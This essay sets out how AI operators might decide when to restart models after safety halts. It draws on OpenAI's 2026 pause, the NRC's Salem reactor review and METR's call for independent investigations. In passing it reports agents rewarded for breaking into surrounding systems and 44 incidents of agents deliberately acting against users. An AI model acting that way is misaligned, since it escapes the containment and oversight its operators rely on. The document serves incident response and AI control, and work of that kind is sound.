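OpenAI was much more cautious the second time it tried to resume work. It initially paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload (a training run, test or other job) to decide whether it could safely resume.

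| Condition | What OpenAI required |
|---|---|
| Isolation | Stronger sandboxes for code that models write |
| Network | Controls meant to ensure that breaking into one workload or service does not open a route to the internet |
| Monitoring | Monitors on all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Extra rules for Astra, its next model | The strictest security, and monitoring whenever the model uses tools |

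The company estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it. A $1 million workload would therefore cost about $1.2 million, which gives research teams a reason to seek exemptions.

OpenAI did not automatically let even its lower-risk hacking tests resume, and it gave safety research priority in moving to the new environments. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run had to wait for evidence from smaller runs that the safeguards worked and the models behaved as intended. This order was sensible because a small run can reveal a problem while it is still easy to stop. But OpenAI did not specify how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders can't tell whether the eventual decision meets a fixed standard or is rushed to meet a deadline.

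On 26 August, OpenAI reported that some research workloads were slowly resuming and others still needed upgrades. It has since released Astra, so much of the paused work must have restarted. The release does not show whether the largest run has gone ahead.

### What a restart decision must establish

An AI operator could adapt the reactor review by requiring written answers to four questions before any restart.

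| Question | Convincing evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the behaviour? | An account of why the agent acted as it did, checked against records it could not alter | The name of the software flaw it used |
| Was the halt complete? | A search for every copy, password and program the agent could have left running | No new alarms |
| Is the same path closed? | Testers have tried the old route and looked for similar ones | The original attack now fails |
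| Who approves the restart? | Two named people, neither responsible for the delayed project | Agreement from the team that wants its system back |

The repair also has to match the cause. After Salem, a task force recommended adding a second, different shutdown system to reactors of the same make. At a meeting recorded by the NRC, W. Kerr pointed out that the task force had blamed poor maintenance and management, and asked, "How does this fix match the problem?" A second system could still have helped, since poor maintenance might not disable both in the same way, but it would not have corrected the maintenance.

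OpenAI's network controls raise the same issue. They limit what agents can reach but don't correct the training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking into the systems around them. An operator might reasonably restart such a model in a well-isolated environment before correcting its training. The approval should state that the training is still uncorrected and cover only that environment. Otherwise another team may take it as permission to give the model internet access.

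A restart should need two approvers, one who understands the model's behaviour and one who understands the security of the systems it uses. If they disagree, the system should stay off until someone more senior has heard both. OpenAI has promised rules on who may approve a restart, but the plan in its August report did not name the roles.

### When nobody finds the cause

Sometimes an investigation finds neither evidence of rogue behaviour nor an innocent explanation. It is tempting to record the alarm as false, but the missing explanation may itself be a bad sign. Suppose there is a 42% chance that an alarm is real. Investigators normally find an innocent explanation for 90% of false alarms, and clear proof of trouble for half of real ones. If they find neither, the probability that the alarm is real becomes

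0.42 × 0.5 / (0.42 × 0.5 + 0.58 × 0.1) ≈ 78%

If the investigators could explain only 20% of false alarms but prove 80% of real ones, the same inconclusive result would lower the probability that the alarm is real to about 15%. An operator therefore needs to know how often its investigations succeed. It can find out by planting harmless faults, staging misbehaviour, and checking how many of these cases its investigators explain.

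The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced a version of this problem at Salem. Its investigators found several possible causes of the breakers' failure, including wear, dirt and poor lubrication, and suspected that they had combined. The NRC did not require a complete explanation before the restart. Salem had to install new parts that had worked 25 times in the manufacturer's tests, and the parts then had to work ten more times in the breakers. A single failure would be enough to reject a part. The NRC also required monthly tests after the restart and further study of how the parts wore out.

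Those conditions were sensible, but 35 successes in a row rule out only a failure rate above about 8%, at 95% confidence. An AI operator may need to rule out much rarer failures. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, a trial of 100 runs has a 90% chance of showing nothing wrong. The operator would need about 3,000 clean runs to rule out that rate at 95% confidence, assuming the runs are independent and resemble real work. OpenAI's agents became more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, so even thousands of short runs could have been misleading.

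After an unexplained alarm, the operator should restart in stages, beginning with a few agents that have no internet access and no valuable passwords. The operator should watch for the original signal and, if it recurs, halt at a lower probability that the AI is rogue than before. Each permission should need separate approval before it is restored, so that restrictions don't lapse just because a month has passed without an alarm. If the system can't do useful work without dangerous access, and the possible damage is permanent, the operator may have to keep it off.

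### Learning from needless halts

A halt can be the right decision even if it turns out to have been needless. The review should judge the decision by what the responder knew at the time, and use what staff learned later to improve the estimates used to set the threshold.

The record should contain the original signal, the responder's estimate of the danger, the measure used, the time needed to clear the alarm and the full cost of the halt. Suppose the operator set the threshold for pausing at 1%, assuming that a pause costs $50,000 and prevents $5 million of damage. If records show that pauses cost $200,000, the threshold should rise to 4%, though the responder who followed the old threshold did nothing wrong.

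A long run of needless halts is weaker evidence that the threshold is too low than it appears. If every alarm has a 1% chance of being real, the probability that 50 in a row are false is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

Managers who raise the threshold after 50 needless halts may be reacting to an ordinary result. They would do better to study why the monitor raised those alarms. If the same legitimate backup job caused 30 of them, engineers can adjust the monitor to recognise that job without changing the threshold.

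The Salem investigators considered a rule under which operators would stop the reactor based on a single alarm panel, even though the condition behind the alarm might already have passed. The NRC staff expected such needless shutdowns to be rare enough to accept. They judged the operators' response on 22 February prompt and fully satisfactory, attributed the detached handle to unfamiliarity with the switch, and told the company to look for a way to secure the handle permanently.

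An AI operator can follow that example by keeping these reviews separate from decisions about pay and promotion, except where someone halted a system in bad faith. Reviewing every halt the same way, as Salem agreed to do with every reactor shutdown, helps because a review then doesn't imply an accusation.

Collecting the records also helps staff find patterns. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites aviation, healthcare and industry, where formal systems gather reports of near misses as well as accidents. After Salem, a separate NRC review considered whether studying trends could predict such failures, and the plant's two earlier breaker failures suggest that it sometimes could.

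### METR's case for independent investigations

On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for outside researchers to investigate why AI agents act against people's intentions. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it. According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, submitted testimony on AI agent incidents to the US Senate on 30 September.

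The investigators would first establish what the agents did, whether they tried to deceive people and whether they might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the training that produced the behaviour and assess whether the planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, they would need enough access to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

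Salem is good evidence for using outside investigators. The plant's own review missed the first failure, and staff found it only after inspectors asked questions. METR also has reason to think the problem is wider than one company, since its May 2026 report documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and few companies would keep an important product off for that long. A narrower first investigation could establish enough to justify a restricted restart, while the model that caused the incident stays isolated and the full investigation continues.

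OpenAI told the METR and Redwood Research investigators that even OpenAI's own researchers could not use the main model. Locking the model away reduced the risk of another attack, but it also prevented anyone from reproducing the behaviour or testing a remedy on the same model. It would be better to let a few approved investigators run it on a machine with no outside connection.

Companies may also fear that outsiders will leak secrets or expose a dangerous model to thieves. The fear is reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Investigators who work on the company's premises, as METR's team did at OpenAI, don't need to take copies away.

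Independence is harder to secure. The agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation excluded OpenAI's remedies, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* points out. The investigators therefore could not answer one of METR's central questions, whether the fixes would work. METR also has an interest in the proposal, because it raises money partly to investigate AI incidents. A public regulator with a legal right of access would depend less on a company's goodwill. It could still hire METR or other specialists, but the company under investigation would no longer decide what they examine.
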